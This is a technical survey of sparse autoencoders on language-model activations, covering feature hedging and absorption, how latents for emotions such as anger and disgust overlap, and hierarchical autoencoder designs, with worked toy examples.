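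To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that a new latent then learned, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that component. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared this with a copy without the extra latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. In their artificial examples, absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder, so they attribute movement in the decoder to hedging.

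They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it occurred at every width. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent web page style sheets. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets but also to other files. This looks like a parent losing a child's component, although it is only one example.

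Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. Changing the width alone reduces one of these errors but increases the other, so some newer designs try to balance them.

Hedging requires only a correlation, so it can also affect emotions that do not form a hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues made two features occur together more often than chance without nesting them, the single latent mixed them under a weak $L_1$ penalty but not under a strong one. When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. A narrow dictionary might therefore give joy a direction that points partly away from sadness, even if the network stores the two emotions in perpendicular directions. With enough latents, the SAE separated correlated features correctly as long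 as neither implied the other.

Such mixtures can have causes other than width. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that dictionaries with too few active latents per token mix correlated features, and that many commonly used dictionaries have this problem. They add that a mixed latent is not always a mistake, because networks themselves sometimes merge correlated features. If a network stores two emotions along one direction because they nearly always occur together, a dictionary with a single latent for both describes that network correctly.

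## Overlap among sparse features for different emotions

Two emotions overlap most plainly when a dictionary has a single latent for both. They can also have separate latents that fire on the same texts or whose decoder directions are not perpendicular. Such overlap does not by itself establish that the emotions share a parent feature, because a parent can produce different kinds of overlap in different dictionaries, and the amount a study finds depends heavily on its rule for assigning latents to emotions.

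### Shared latents, co-firing and decoder directions

Suppose that grief and loneliness both contain sadness. Let $w_1$ be the direction for sadness, and let $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the directions that grief and loneliness, respectively, add to it. Assume all three have length one and are perpendicular to each other. A text expressing grief then has the activation $w_1 + w_2$, and one expressing loneliness has $w_1 + w_3$.

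In a faithful dictionary, which has one latent for each direction, the sadness latent fires on both kinds of text. The usual measure of sharing between two sets of latents is the Jaccard index,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} ,$$

the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Grief and loneliness have two latents each and share one, so $J = 1/3$. If the dictionary absorbs sadness instead, each emotion has a single latent along its whole vector. The two emotions then share no latent, but their decoder directions have a cosine of 1/2 because both include sadness.

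Latents for dissimilar emotions can overlap too. For example, texts about the first day at a new job might often express both pride and fear, and the latents for both would then fire together.

| Case | Jaccard index | Do the emotions' own latents fire together? | Cosine of those latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loneliness, faithful dictionary | 1/3 | No | 0 |
| Grief and loneliness, absorbing dictionary | 0 | No | 1/2 |
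| Pride and fear, no common component | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same network, so a Jaccard index of 0 doesn't rule out a common parent. A researcher who finds no shared latents should still check the decoder directions. The experiments in *A is for Absorption* give some reason to expect the result in the second row in practice.

*MetaSAEs* (2026), which tests a training method meant to produce latents that are less composite, uses the φ coefficient to measure how often latents fire together. φ is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 for independent latents, however often each one fires, but for a nested pair it depends on their frequencies, so a perfectly nested parent and child can have only a modest φ. For example, if a child fires on 5 per cent of texts and its parent on 25 per cent, including all of the child's, φ is 0.40. If the parent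 fires on 50 per cent, still including all of the child's, φ drops to 0.23.

### Anger and disgust in seven models

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, made the most detailed measurements of overlap between emotions. They wanted to know why language models recognise disgust and surprise poorly. They studied two Gemma 2 models, four Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for every layer. Their 9,870 texts came from collections in which people reported their own emotions, limited to Ekman's six: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They added "the emotion implied is:" after each text and compared the model's scores for the six words.

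They chose the latents for each emotion in four steps:

1. Record activations at the last token of the prompt, and drop latents that fire on less than 1 per cent of the texts. For each emotion, keep the tenth of the latents with the highest mean activation on its texts.
2. Ablate each of these latents and measure the change in the model's score for the emotion.
3. Calculate how evenly the latent affects the six emotions, and keep the latents with concentrated effects.
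4. Rank these by effect and ablate the top ones together. Keep the smallest number beyond which the combined effect stops growing.

This left an average of 251 latents per model and SAE setting, over all layers and emotions. Two pairs of emotions stood out.

| Pair | Mean Jaccard index | Mean correlation of activation strength |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and disgust | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Joy and surprise | 0.05 | 0.30 |

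For anger and disgust, the Jaccard index was 0.19 in Gemma 2 2B and averaged 0.065 in the Gemma 3 12B variants. The sets differ in size, which limits how high the index can go. Gemma 2 2B had 13 latents for anger and 38 for disgust, so the maximum was $13/38$, or 0.34. An index of 0.19 implies about eight shared latents, more than half of the anger set. In the 12B variants, the same calculation implies that about one in seven anger latents is shared with disgust.

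Several of the eight shared latents may represent the same feature, because the sets combine latents from all layers and a feature that persists through several layers can have a latent in each. Shu and colleagues have evidence that information persists across layers. They ablated an emotion's latents in one layer and restored its latents in the next selected layer to their normal values. This recovered between 51 and 75 per cent of the lost score for disgust, depending on the model, and between 73 and 105 per cent for fear.

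The correlations need some care as well. Each one compares the mean activation of two sets of latents across texts, and a shared latent contributes to both means. If all latents varied independently and by the same amount, the correlation would be

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}} .$$

With the average set sizes, this gives about 0.22 for anger and disgust and 0.10 for joy and surprise. Shared latents could explain nearly half of the first correlation and a third of the second. Zero is too high a baseline, though, because if six emotions were equally common and never occurred together, perfect detectors for any two of them would have a correlation of −0.2. So both pairs seem to have real co-firing beyond the latents they share.

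### What happens when the latents change

To test whether the model depends on these latents, Shu and colleagues ablated all of an emotion's latents in one layer at a time and counted how many correct answers changed. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation changed fewer than 20 per cent of these answers in the earliest layers with such latents and up to around 80 per cent in the last. Across models, fear was the easiest emotion to remove and disgust the hardest.

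They also tried activation patching, which means copying activations recorded on one text into the model while it reads another. Copying an emotion's latents changed the answer to that emotion most effectively for fear and least effectively for disgust. Copying disgust latents frequently changed the answer to anger instead.

The selected sets could explain this result. Some anger latents are also in the disgust set, so the patch copies them too, and an average anger latent affects the score for "anger" about twice as strongly as an average disgust latent affects the score for "disgust". This explanation is simpler than taking the result as a sign that anger is the more general emotion and disgust contains it.

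Another experiment suggests that the models do have a separate signal for disgust. In layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the activations of the disgust latents by eight raised the F1 score for disgust from 0.29 to 0.62 and the average for the other emotions from 0.56 to 0.60. In contrast, multiplying the activations of the surprise latents by eight in layer 20 lowered the F1 score for surprise from 0.30 to 0.13 and the average for the others from 0.56 to 0.22. Shu and colleagues attribute this to surprise latents that are weakly active on texts about other emotions. Disgust shares more latents with anger than surprise does with joy, yet disgust was easier to adjust on its own. The Jaccard index is therefore a poor guide to how independently a model can use its signals for two emotions.

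Some sets also seem to contain narrower concepts. Shu and colleagues used k-means to group the latents for joy, disgust and sadness by the texts that activated them. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the joy latents divided into enjoyable experiences, such as a trip to an aquarium with a boyfriend, and achievements, such as admission to a first-choice university. In Gemma 2 2B, the disgust latents divided into physical disgust, such as at someone eating live worms, and disgust at behaviour, such as a fellow soldier's cruelty. The sadness latents did not divide cleanly, because most of their clusters centred on loss, including separation and bereavement.

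The divisions are loose. The experiences include winning a race, and the social offences include spitting in the street. K-means also divides any set of latents into as many groups as the researcher requests. The result for sadness may come from the texts, since people writing about a time they felt sad may mostly describe losses. With such texts, it would be hard for any method to distinguish a latent for sadness from one for grief.

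### What the entropy filter removes

The third selection step matters most for hierarchies. Let $w_e$ be the change in the score for emotion $e$ when the researchers ablate a latent. They calculate the latent's share of effect on each emotion and then the normalised entropy of these shares,

$$p_e = \frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'} |w_{e'}|}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log 6} \sum_e p_e \log p_e .$$

$H$ is 0 for a latent that affects one emotion and 1 for a latent that affects all six equally. A statistical model then divides the latents into low-entropy and high-entropy groups, and the researchers keep only the low-entropy one. Here are the values for some invented latents.

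| Effect of the latent | $H$ |
|---|---|
| Raises anger only | 0 |
| Raises anger and disgust equally | 0.39 |
| Raises anger, disgust, fear and sadness equally | 0.77 |
| Raises those four and lowers joy and surprise by the same amount | 1 |
| Raises all six equally | 1 |

Discarding the last latent makes sense for Shu and colleagues' question, because that latent never changes which of the six words scores highest. But the formula ignores signs, so it cannot distinguish that latent from the one above it, which separates the four unpleasant emotions from the other two. A general latent for negative emotion would look like the third or fourth row, and the filter would probably remove it.

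The Jaccard indices therefore measure only the overlap that remains after a filter that selects against shared latents. They are evidence that anger and disgust share some latents, but not that the dictionaries lack a more general one. Shu and colleagues found a group of latents with strong and fairly uniform effects on all six emotions. Someone looking for parent latents should start with that group and examine the signs of the effects.

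### How other selection rules change the answer

A more generous rule for assigning latents to emotions can produce overlap almost everywhere. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from words that people associate with each of 26 emotions. For each emotion, it selected up to ten words whose latent activations were most similar to those of the emotion's name. The emotion's set included every latent that fired on at least one of these words. In layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the 26 English sets together contained 8,249 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents.

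It is unlikely that half of a dictionary's latents are about emotion. Each set had about 1,277 latents, so a latent in the combined set belonged to about four emotions on average. Random sets of the same size would cover about 14,400 latents, each belonging to 2.3 sets on average. The emotions therefore share more latents than expected by chance, but the sharing may have nothing to do with emotion. The rule does not compare emotion words with unemotional words, so a latent for abstract nouns could count towards all 26 emotions. Groups of ten words for tools, foods or buildings would be a better baseline than random sets.

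The figure also depends on the layer. In layer 20 the combined set shrinks to 4,595 latents, each belonging to about seven emotions, and in layer 31 it shrinks to 2,437, each belonging to fewer than three. Wu and colleagues accept some redundancy in return for broad coverage. Their sets do contain information about emotion, since the latents common to the English and Chinese sets predicted people's valence and arousal ratings for words about as well as the whole dictionary did. To get a direction for steering, Wu and colleagues used a stricter method, which reduced the 986 latents for fear to 45.

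The direction of inclusion also reverses if we count latents that fire on any of an emotion's words instead of only those that fire on all of them. Suppose every grief word is also a sadness word. Counting latents that fire on any word makes every grief latent a sadness latent, whereas counting only those that fire on every word, as in the lattices of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, makes every sadness latent a grief latent.

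In Gemma 2 2B, most anger latents are also disgust latents, but most disgust latents are not anger latents. This pattern would make disgust roughly a child of anger under the "every word" rule, as in Shaver's tree, but anger the child under the "any word" rule. Shu and colleagues selected latents by average activation and ablation effect, which matches neither rule, so their sets don't show which emotion is the parent.

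Comparing emotional text with neutral text is a reasonable compromise, because it excludes latents for ordinary language but not those that several emotions share. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) used eight emotions and kept latents with an activation above 5 on emotional text and below 1 on neutral text. This left 310 of the 16,384 latents in layer 22. The emotions still looked very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 in that layer and 0.94 in layer 13.

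Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, also compared emotions with a neutral condition, but found no sharing among the latents they selected. They studied IndexTTS2, a system in which a language model plans the speech before other components produce the sound, and trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on one layer of that language model. The system spoke the same sentences in the same voices, either neutrally or with anger, happiness or sadness. For each latent $i$ and emotion $e$, the researchers calculated

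$$\Delta_i^{(e)} = r_i^{(e)} - r_i^{(\text{neutral})} ,$$

where $r_i$ is the share of utterances in which the latent fires at least once. They kept the six latents with the highest scores for each emotion, and no latent appeared in more than one of the three lists. The top six for anger all had a score of 1, which means that they fired in every angry utterance and in no neutral one.

This rule allows emotions to share latents. A latent for emotional speech in general could have scored 1 for all three emotions, so the result is some evidence against a dominant latent of that kind. However, six latents are a tiny part of the dictionary, and if more than six had perfect scores, the lists would omit some of them. Du and colleagues note that other thresholds might reveal some overlap. They also trained a dictionary of 10,240 latents, in which emotion was spread across more latents and was more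 fragmented. Such splitting makes it easier for short lists to have no latents in common. The lists also omit disgust, so they provide no evidence about the pair of emotions that overlapped most in text.

Studies of single neurons suggest that short lists of the most selective units can miss broader similarities. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.5 per cent of neurons most selective for emotion in each of eight languages. The Jaccard index between languages was mostly below 0.10, but the full rankings of neurons were also correlated, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in two of the models and up to about 0.6 in another. Even an index of 0.10 is well above chance, since two random selections of 0.5 per cent would have an index of about 0.0025.

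For such small selections, comparing pairs with one another is more informative than comparing them with a perfect score of 1. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) did this for neurons that respond to emotional voices and to emotional faces. The indices were small, but they tended to be higher when the voice and the face expressed the same emotion.

Some rules for selecting latents determine the measured overlap in advance. In an informal experiment on Gemma 3 1B with two stories for each of twelve emotions, the similarity between any two emotions was exactly 0 when the comparison included only latents that fired for a single emotion. This is true by definition, because two emotions can't share such a latent. With all latents included, the similarities were between 0.95 and 0.99.

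### Common parent, mixed emotion or ambiguous label

The overlap between anger and disgust remained even after a filter that worked against it, and a common parent may explain it. We would expect a close link from Shaver's tree, where disgust is a small cluster inside anger. However, k-means grouped Claude's emotion vector for "disgusted" with fear, so the link with anger may depend on the model or the method.

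General unpleasantness is unlikely to fully explain the overlap between anger and disgust. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) measured how well emotion labels predict the separately rated valence of a text. On 1,192 news headlines, the scores were 0.66 for disgust, 0.61 for fear and 0.60 for anger. If unpleasantness were what these emotions shared, anger should overlap with fear about as much as with disgust, but Shu and colleagues found the most overlap between anger and disgust. Their filter also tends to exclude very general latents. Anger and disgust therefore probably share something narrower than negative emotion.

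Surprise, by contrast, had a score of only 0.22 on the headlines, because a surprise can be good or bad. The link between joy and surprise may therefore depend on which surprises people chose to write about. In texts about unpleasant surprises, the link might be with fear instead.

Different emotions may share a latent for something other than an emotion. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", attributes that may share a latent for "yellow". Anger and disgust might similarly share a latent for other people's bad behaviour, which can cause both. This latent would respond to the bad behaviour described in many angry and disgusted texts without representing a broader kind of emotion.

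Mixed emotions in the texts could also produce the overlap. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) notes that features often occur together because an input mixes several concepts or because the concepts themselves are correlated. A person who describes a drunk man's insults may have felt both anger and disgust but reported only disgust. Suppose the six labels are equally common, 43 per cent of the texts labelled with anger also express disgust, and 43 per cent of those labelled with disgust also express anger. Perfect detectors for the two emotions would then have a correlation of 0.48, the same as the observed average, even if they shared no latents. The true share of mixed texts is unknown, but 43 per cent would not be implausibly high.

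The overlap may also arise because the labels are ambiguous, so that two people would use different words for the same feeling. Shu and colleagues concede that their experiments can't fully separate this ambiguity from the way the model organises emotions. They also recorded activations just before the model answered, so latents for both emotions might be active simply because "anger" and "disgust" were both plausible next words.

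These explanations predict different results on the right data.

| Explanation | Texts or activations to examine | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Common parent | Texts that readers rate as purely angry or purely disgusted | The same latents fire on both |
| Mixed emotion | Texts in which the same reader finds both emotions | The overlap is concentrated here |
| Ambiguous labels | Texts in which each reader finds one emotion, but readers disagree about which | The overlap is concentrated here |
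| Two plausible answers | Activations from the middle of the text, before the question | The overlap largely disappears |

The first three tests need more than a single label per text. The tweets in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* come closer, because each tweet can have several of eleven emotion labels as well as a separate valence rating. The headlines are rated for the strength of each of six emotions, which would help identify pure cases. If some latents fired on both purely angry and purely disgusted texts, researchers would still need calm descriptions of bad behaviour, such as court reports, to tell whether those latents respond to the emotion or to its cause.

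## Autoencoders designed to keep general and specific features

Ordinary training for sparsity discourages general latents, such as one that responds to both anger and disgust. Since 2025, researchers have tried to preserve general latents by changing the loss, the encoder or the structure of the dictionary. Most of the new designs reduce absorption, at least on the first-letter test. It is harder to tell whether their hierarchies exist in the network itself, because several designs build in the parent-child relation that researchers would want to measure.

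### Nested reconstruction

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of dictionaries in which each one contains all the smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of cut-off points. For each cut-off $m$, the SAE has to reconstruct the activation from the first $m$ latents alone, and training minimises the sum of the errors,

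$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. (A further term discourages dead latents.) The encoder calculates the activations $f_i$ only once, so a latent has the same activation at every level.

Suppose a model reads "She still lays two places for supper, although he died in March", and its activation is $2s + l + h$, where $s$, $l$ and $h$ are perpendicular unit vectors for sadness, loss and household life. Suppose also that a Matryoshka SAE has a narrow level with latents for sadness and household life, and a full level that adds a grief latent. The table compares two ways of encoding the sentence.

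| Encoding | Narrow level | Squared error | Full level | Squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness latent fires, grief latent adds $l$ | $2s + h$ | 1 | $2s + l + h$ | 0 | 1 |
| Grief latent absorbs sadness | $h$ | 5 | $2s + l + h$ | 0 | 5 |

An ordinary SAE has only the full level, where both encodings have zero error and the absorbing one is sparser, with two active latents instead of three. In the Matryoshka SAE, a gap in the sadness latent increases the error at the narrow level because that level has no grief latent to fill it.

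Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and levels ending at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. With an average of 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE used one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE used three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70 per cent instead of 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

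An example from a small model trained on children's stories is closer to a hierarchy of meanings. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and another for female names without such exceptions.

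The protection only works if a level ends between the parent and the child. If the latents for sadness and grief are numbers 3,000 and 5,000, every level in the Gemma experiment contains either both or neither, and absorption incurs no extra penalty. Random cut-offs would sometimes separate such a pair, but when Bussmann and colleagues tried them, they scored slightly worse than fixed ones. As with feature splitting, the order of the latents is a poor guide to how general they are, because frequent concepts tend to come first. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nested training does not guarantee the same latents in another run or at another sparsity.

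Narrow levels also invite hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a child that has no latent at its level. The earlier example with 20 per cent sad texts and 5 per cent grieving ones gives a sense of the size. A dictionary with a single latent gave it a direction of $w_1 + 0.24\,w_2$, where $w_1$ stands for sadness and $w_2$ for what grief adds. Now suppose that a Matryoshka SAE has one level with this latent and another that adds a grief latent. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the sadness latent and $w_1$, and we ignore the sparsity penalty, the lowest possible loss is

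$$0.4 \sin^2\varphi + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi) .$$

The error on sad texts counts at both levels, because the grief latent cannot correct it, while the error on grieving texts counts only at the narrow level. The minimum is at $\tan 2\varphi = 1/4$, which gives the direction $w_1 + 0.12\,w_2$. Nesting therefore halves the mixture in this example but does not remove it. In the Gemma experiment, the innermost level had 2,048 latents, within the range where Chanin and colleagues found the strongest hedging in ordinary SAEs.

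Another variant nests sparsity levels instead of widths. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation from its few strongest latents, and again from a larger number of them. This protects a parent latent less, because the strongest latent may not be a general one. If the grief latent in the passage absorbs sadness, it has a strength of $\sqrt5$ and on its own leaves an error of 1. The faithful sadness latent has a strength of 2 and on its own leaves an error of 2, so nested sparsity would favour absorption in this case.

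### Encoding one latent at a time

An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one by one. The encoder starts with the whole activation as the residual $r$. It picks the latent whose direction $d$ has the highest dot product with $r$, gives it that dot product as its activation, and subtracts its contribution:

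$$r' = r - (d \cdot r)\, d .$$

It then repeats the procedure with $r'$. Because $d$ has length one, $d \cdot r' = 0$, so the new residual is perpendicular to the latent just chosen.

This fits the geometry that Park and colleagues describe, in which the offset from a parent to its child is perpendicular to the parent. If the encoder selects sadness first for the passage about supper, $l + h$ remains, and the grief latent only has to represent what grief adds to sadness. The algorithm guarantees that the residual is perpendicular only to the most recent choice, but Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly perpendicular to all earlier choices too.

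They tested the design on artificial data with 20 concepts: 11 at the top level, three of which had three children each. An ordinary ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but gave siblings partly opposing directions, which they did not have in the data. Hedging would explain this. If a parent latent contains the average of its children's distinctive parts, the child latents have to represent deviations from that average, which oppose one another. The Matching Pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, as long as siblings were not too similar. When they were very similar, it preserved the levels but represented the siblings less accurately.

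On activations from four image models, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more variance than the other designs at the same sparsity. It can also select more latents after training, and each extra step can only reduce the error, whereas a TopK SAE may get worse when $k$ changes. Its encoder is slower because it has to compare the residual with the dictionary again for every active latent. Costa and colleagues present the design as a tool for studying hierarchical features and say they do not claim that it is better in general. They add that a greedy algorithm may miss the best combination of latents.

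Absorption can also happen when the encoder chooses latents in sequence. Suppose the dictionary contains a latent along the whole grief vector, $(2s + l)/\sqrt5$. Its dot product with the passage's activation is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, while the sadness latent's is 2, so the encoder selects the grief latent first. The residual is then $h$, and the sadness latent never fires. If the encoder may select only two latents, this dictionary reconstructs the activation better than the faithful one. Something like this may happen in trained models, since Grandien and colleagues usually got an empty graph when they looked for hierarchies in these SAEs' co-activations.

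### Trees inside the dictionary

Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs do not specify which latent is the parent of which. The H-SAE does. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, a team that includes Park, turned his account of parents and offsets into an architecture. It has an ordinary TopK SAE at the top and a small SAE, called an expert, attached to each top-level latent. In the same invented illustration as before, the H-SAE would process the passage about supper like this:

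1. The top-level encoder scores the activation for every general latent and keeps the 32 highest scores. Among them are sadness, with a strength of 2, and household life, with a strength of 1. Together they reconstruct $2s + h$.
2. The sadness latent's expert projects the activation into a space of four dimensions. The expert has 16 sublatents, including grief, loneliness and regret.
3. The expert keeps only its strongest sublatent, which is grief, and maps it back into the full space. This adds $l$.
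4. The expert for household life does the same. If none of its sublatents fits the passage, its contribution is close to zero.
5. The sum is $2s + l + h$. The expert for joy never runs, because the joy latent is inactive.

Here sparsity doesn't encourage the model to turn off the parent latent, sadness, because the grief sublatent can fire only if sadness does, and only top-level latents count toward the limit of 32. Training also penalises the top level's own reconstruction error, with a weight of 0.1, so that top-level latents help reconstruct the input as well as activate experts.

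Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 sublatents per expert, an H-SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. It also had a lower rate of absorption for first-letter features, and that rate grew more slowly with width. To check for duplicate latents, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French passages shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in a standard SAE, a small improvement.

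Absorption can still occur among the top-level latents, since a dictionary with thousands of them may well contain a separate latent for grief. One training penalty encourages each latent's encoder row to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction, but this does not prevent absorption, because the absorbing dictionary for sadness and grief in the earlier example meets this condition exactly. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty makes latents easier to combine, and keep it mainly because it prevents dead latents.

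The architecture also allows only two levels, and each expert keeps only one sublatent for a given input, so a text that expresses both grief and loneliness can get only one of them under sadness. Nostalgia would need duplicate sublatents to appear under both sadness and pleasure. The lower concept also need not be a kind of the higher one. The published examples include "divorce" under "marriage" and "Stanford" under "Bay Area", which is the relation of a part to a whole.

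The feature forest in *From Atoms to Trees* has a nearly identical abbreviation, HSAE, but works differently. It consists of four complete SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each of them reconstructs the activation separately. A latent can have one parent, in the next smaller SAE. A loss term with a weight of 0.01 encourages the parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's contributions:

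$$\Big\lVert f_p d_p - \sum_{c \in \text{children}(p)} f_c d_c \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Training also randomly swaps parents for their children, at a rate of 5 per cent, when calculating the reconstruction. Every 5,000 steps, it assigns each latent the most similar latent in the smaller SAE as its new parent, but leaves the least similar 20 per cent without a parent.

A parent and its child belong to different SAEs here, so they do not compete for the same sparsity budget. For the passage about supper, the narrow SAE could contribute $2s$ through a sadness latent and the wider one $2s + l$ through a grief latent. The extra loss term would be 1, because the two contributions differ by $l$. The child thus stores the full grief vector instead of the offset. Absorption can still occur within each SAE, and the narrowest one is again in the range where hedging is strong. The method also sets the share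 of latents without a parent in advance, at 20 per cent. This may force many links, since about 43 per cent of the latents in the larger SAE had no plausible parent in the smaller one in the stitching experiment on GPT-2.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) combines nested levels with a single dictionary. Each latent is either at the top level or has one parent at an earlier level. A gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors of successive levels, as in a Matryoshka SAE. A fixed tree would leave many children attached to parents that rarely fire, so training periodically moves dead latents to parents that need them more.

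The rule for moving them depends only on error. The researchers add up the training loss on all inputs where a parent is active, and call this total its capacity. They then give each free child to the parent with the highest capacity per child, counting the new one. Suppose that sadness has a capacity of 10, fear 6 and surprise 3, and that four children are free. The first goes to sadness and the second to fear. Sadness also gets the other two, because $10/2$ and then $10/3$ are higher than $6/2$ for fear and $3/1$ for surprise. Sadness ends up with three children because it is frequent or badly reconstructed, so the number of children doesn't measure how many kinds of sadness the network distinguishes.

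The gate guarantees that a parent is active on every input where its child is, so perfect coverage in a Tree SAE is no longer evidence for a hierarchy. The grief latent also could not fire on grief without sadness, so such cases would be missed. Cao and colleagues show that firing together is not enough to make two latents parent and child. In one of their SAEs, a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when a latent for expressions of time such as "weekdays" and "morning" was also active. The time latent was only weakly active on those words, and the two latents have no obvious meaning in common. Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on decoder directions to the definition of parent and child, and argue that the summed loss encourages latents to meet it.

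### A penalty across inputs

Sparsity penalties apply to one input at a time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, see this as the root of the problem, because nothing in such a penalty rewards an SAE for using the same latent for sadness in every sad text. Their method keeps the ordinary architecture and adds a penalty that covers a whole batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and add

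$$\cos(d_i, d_j)^2 \,\bigl(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\bigr)$$

to the loss (with negative cosines counted as zero), where $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activations over the batch.

The two dictionaries for sadness and grief show how this works. In a batch of 100 texts with the same proportions as before, 20 express sadness without grief and 5 express grief.

| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
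|---|---|---|
| Sum of all activations ($L_1$) | $30$ | $20 + 5\sqrt2 \approx 27.1$ |
| Sum of the two norms | $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt5 \approx 7.2$ | $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.6$ |
| Weighted by the squared cosine | $0$ | $3.8$ |

The $L_1$ penalty is lower for the absorbing dictionary, while the new penalty is lower for the faithful one. Most of the difference comes from the cosine. The norms alone would favour a little absorption, because their sum falls until the grief latent has absorbed a third of the sadness component, and then rises. Jin and colleagues derive this turning point for the general case. It depends on the ratio of the parent's activity without the child to the child's own contribution. In their SAEs with 65,536 latents, absorption was beyond the turning point in 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorbing pairs. At the median ratio they report, the turning point is about a tenth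 of the parent's component.

They report less splitting and less absorption without a loss of reconstruction quality. But using the cosine also weakens the penalty where training most favours absorption, which is when a child adds a lot to its parent. The latent for "short" in Gemma, which absorbed the letter S, had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for that letter. A pair of latents with that cosine would incur about 1.4 per cent of the full penalty. The latent most similar to the "short" latent may also be one for another word, in which case the penalty would not involve the letter. The method could also discourage separate latents for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety. And since its dictionary is flat, researchers still have to find the hierarchy afterwards.

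### More than one parent

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, published in September, object to the single parent in the H-SAE, the feature forest and Tree SAE. If a child depends on two parents, any tree has to omit one of them, and someone who navigates the tree will get an incomplete idea of what the child means. Adding more links after training does not solve this, because many latents fire together for unrelated reasons. Their adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) therefore compares complete sets of parents. A set can be empty or have one or more members, and it has to meet three conditions:

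- All the parents are active together on a large enough share of the child's inputs.
- The parents' combined contribution resembles the child's contribution.
- Adding the child to its parents reduces the reconstruction error.

The second condition uses the score

$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_c d_c - \sum_{p} f_p d_p \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_c d_c \rVert^2} ,$$

averaged over inputs on which the child is active. Suppose that a nostalgia latent contributes $p + s + n$, where $p$ stands for pleasure, $s$ for sadness and $n$ for whatever nostalgia adds, all perpendicular and of length one. As a single parent, pleasure or sadness scores $1 - 2/3 \approx 0.33$. Together they score $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$, so the pair wins. A set has to beat its subsets and other alternatives by a margin, which is meant to exclude superfluous parents.

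The method then uses the graph in training. To undo absorption, one step moves content that a child shares with its parents back to the parents. Another step adds latents where the reconstruction still has a consistent error. After each round, the method rebuilds the graph from scratch, and stops when the graph and the dictionary hardly change.

In a test on artificial data with 24 features, eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE got the parents right for all 24 and rejected all 32 planted false links. The feature forest was right for ten features and Tree SAE for eight, most of them features without a parent. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features perfectly even though it has no links, so recovering the features does not show that a model has found the hierarchy. The test favours AG-SAE, because the feature forest and Tree SAE cannot represent features with two parents.

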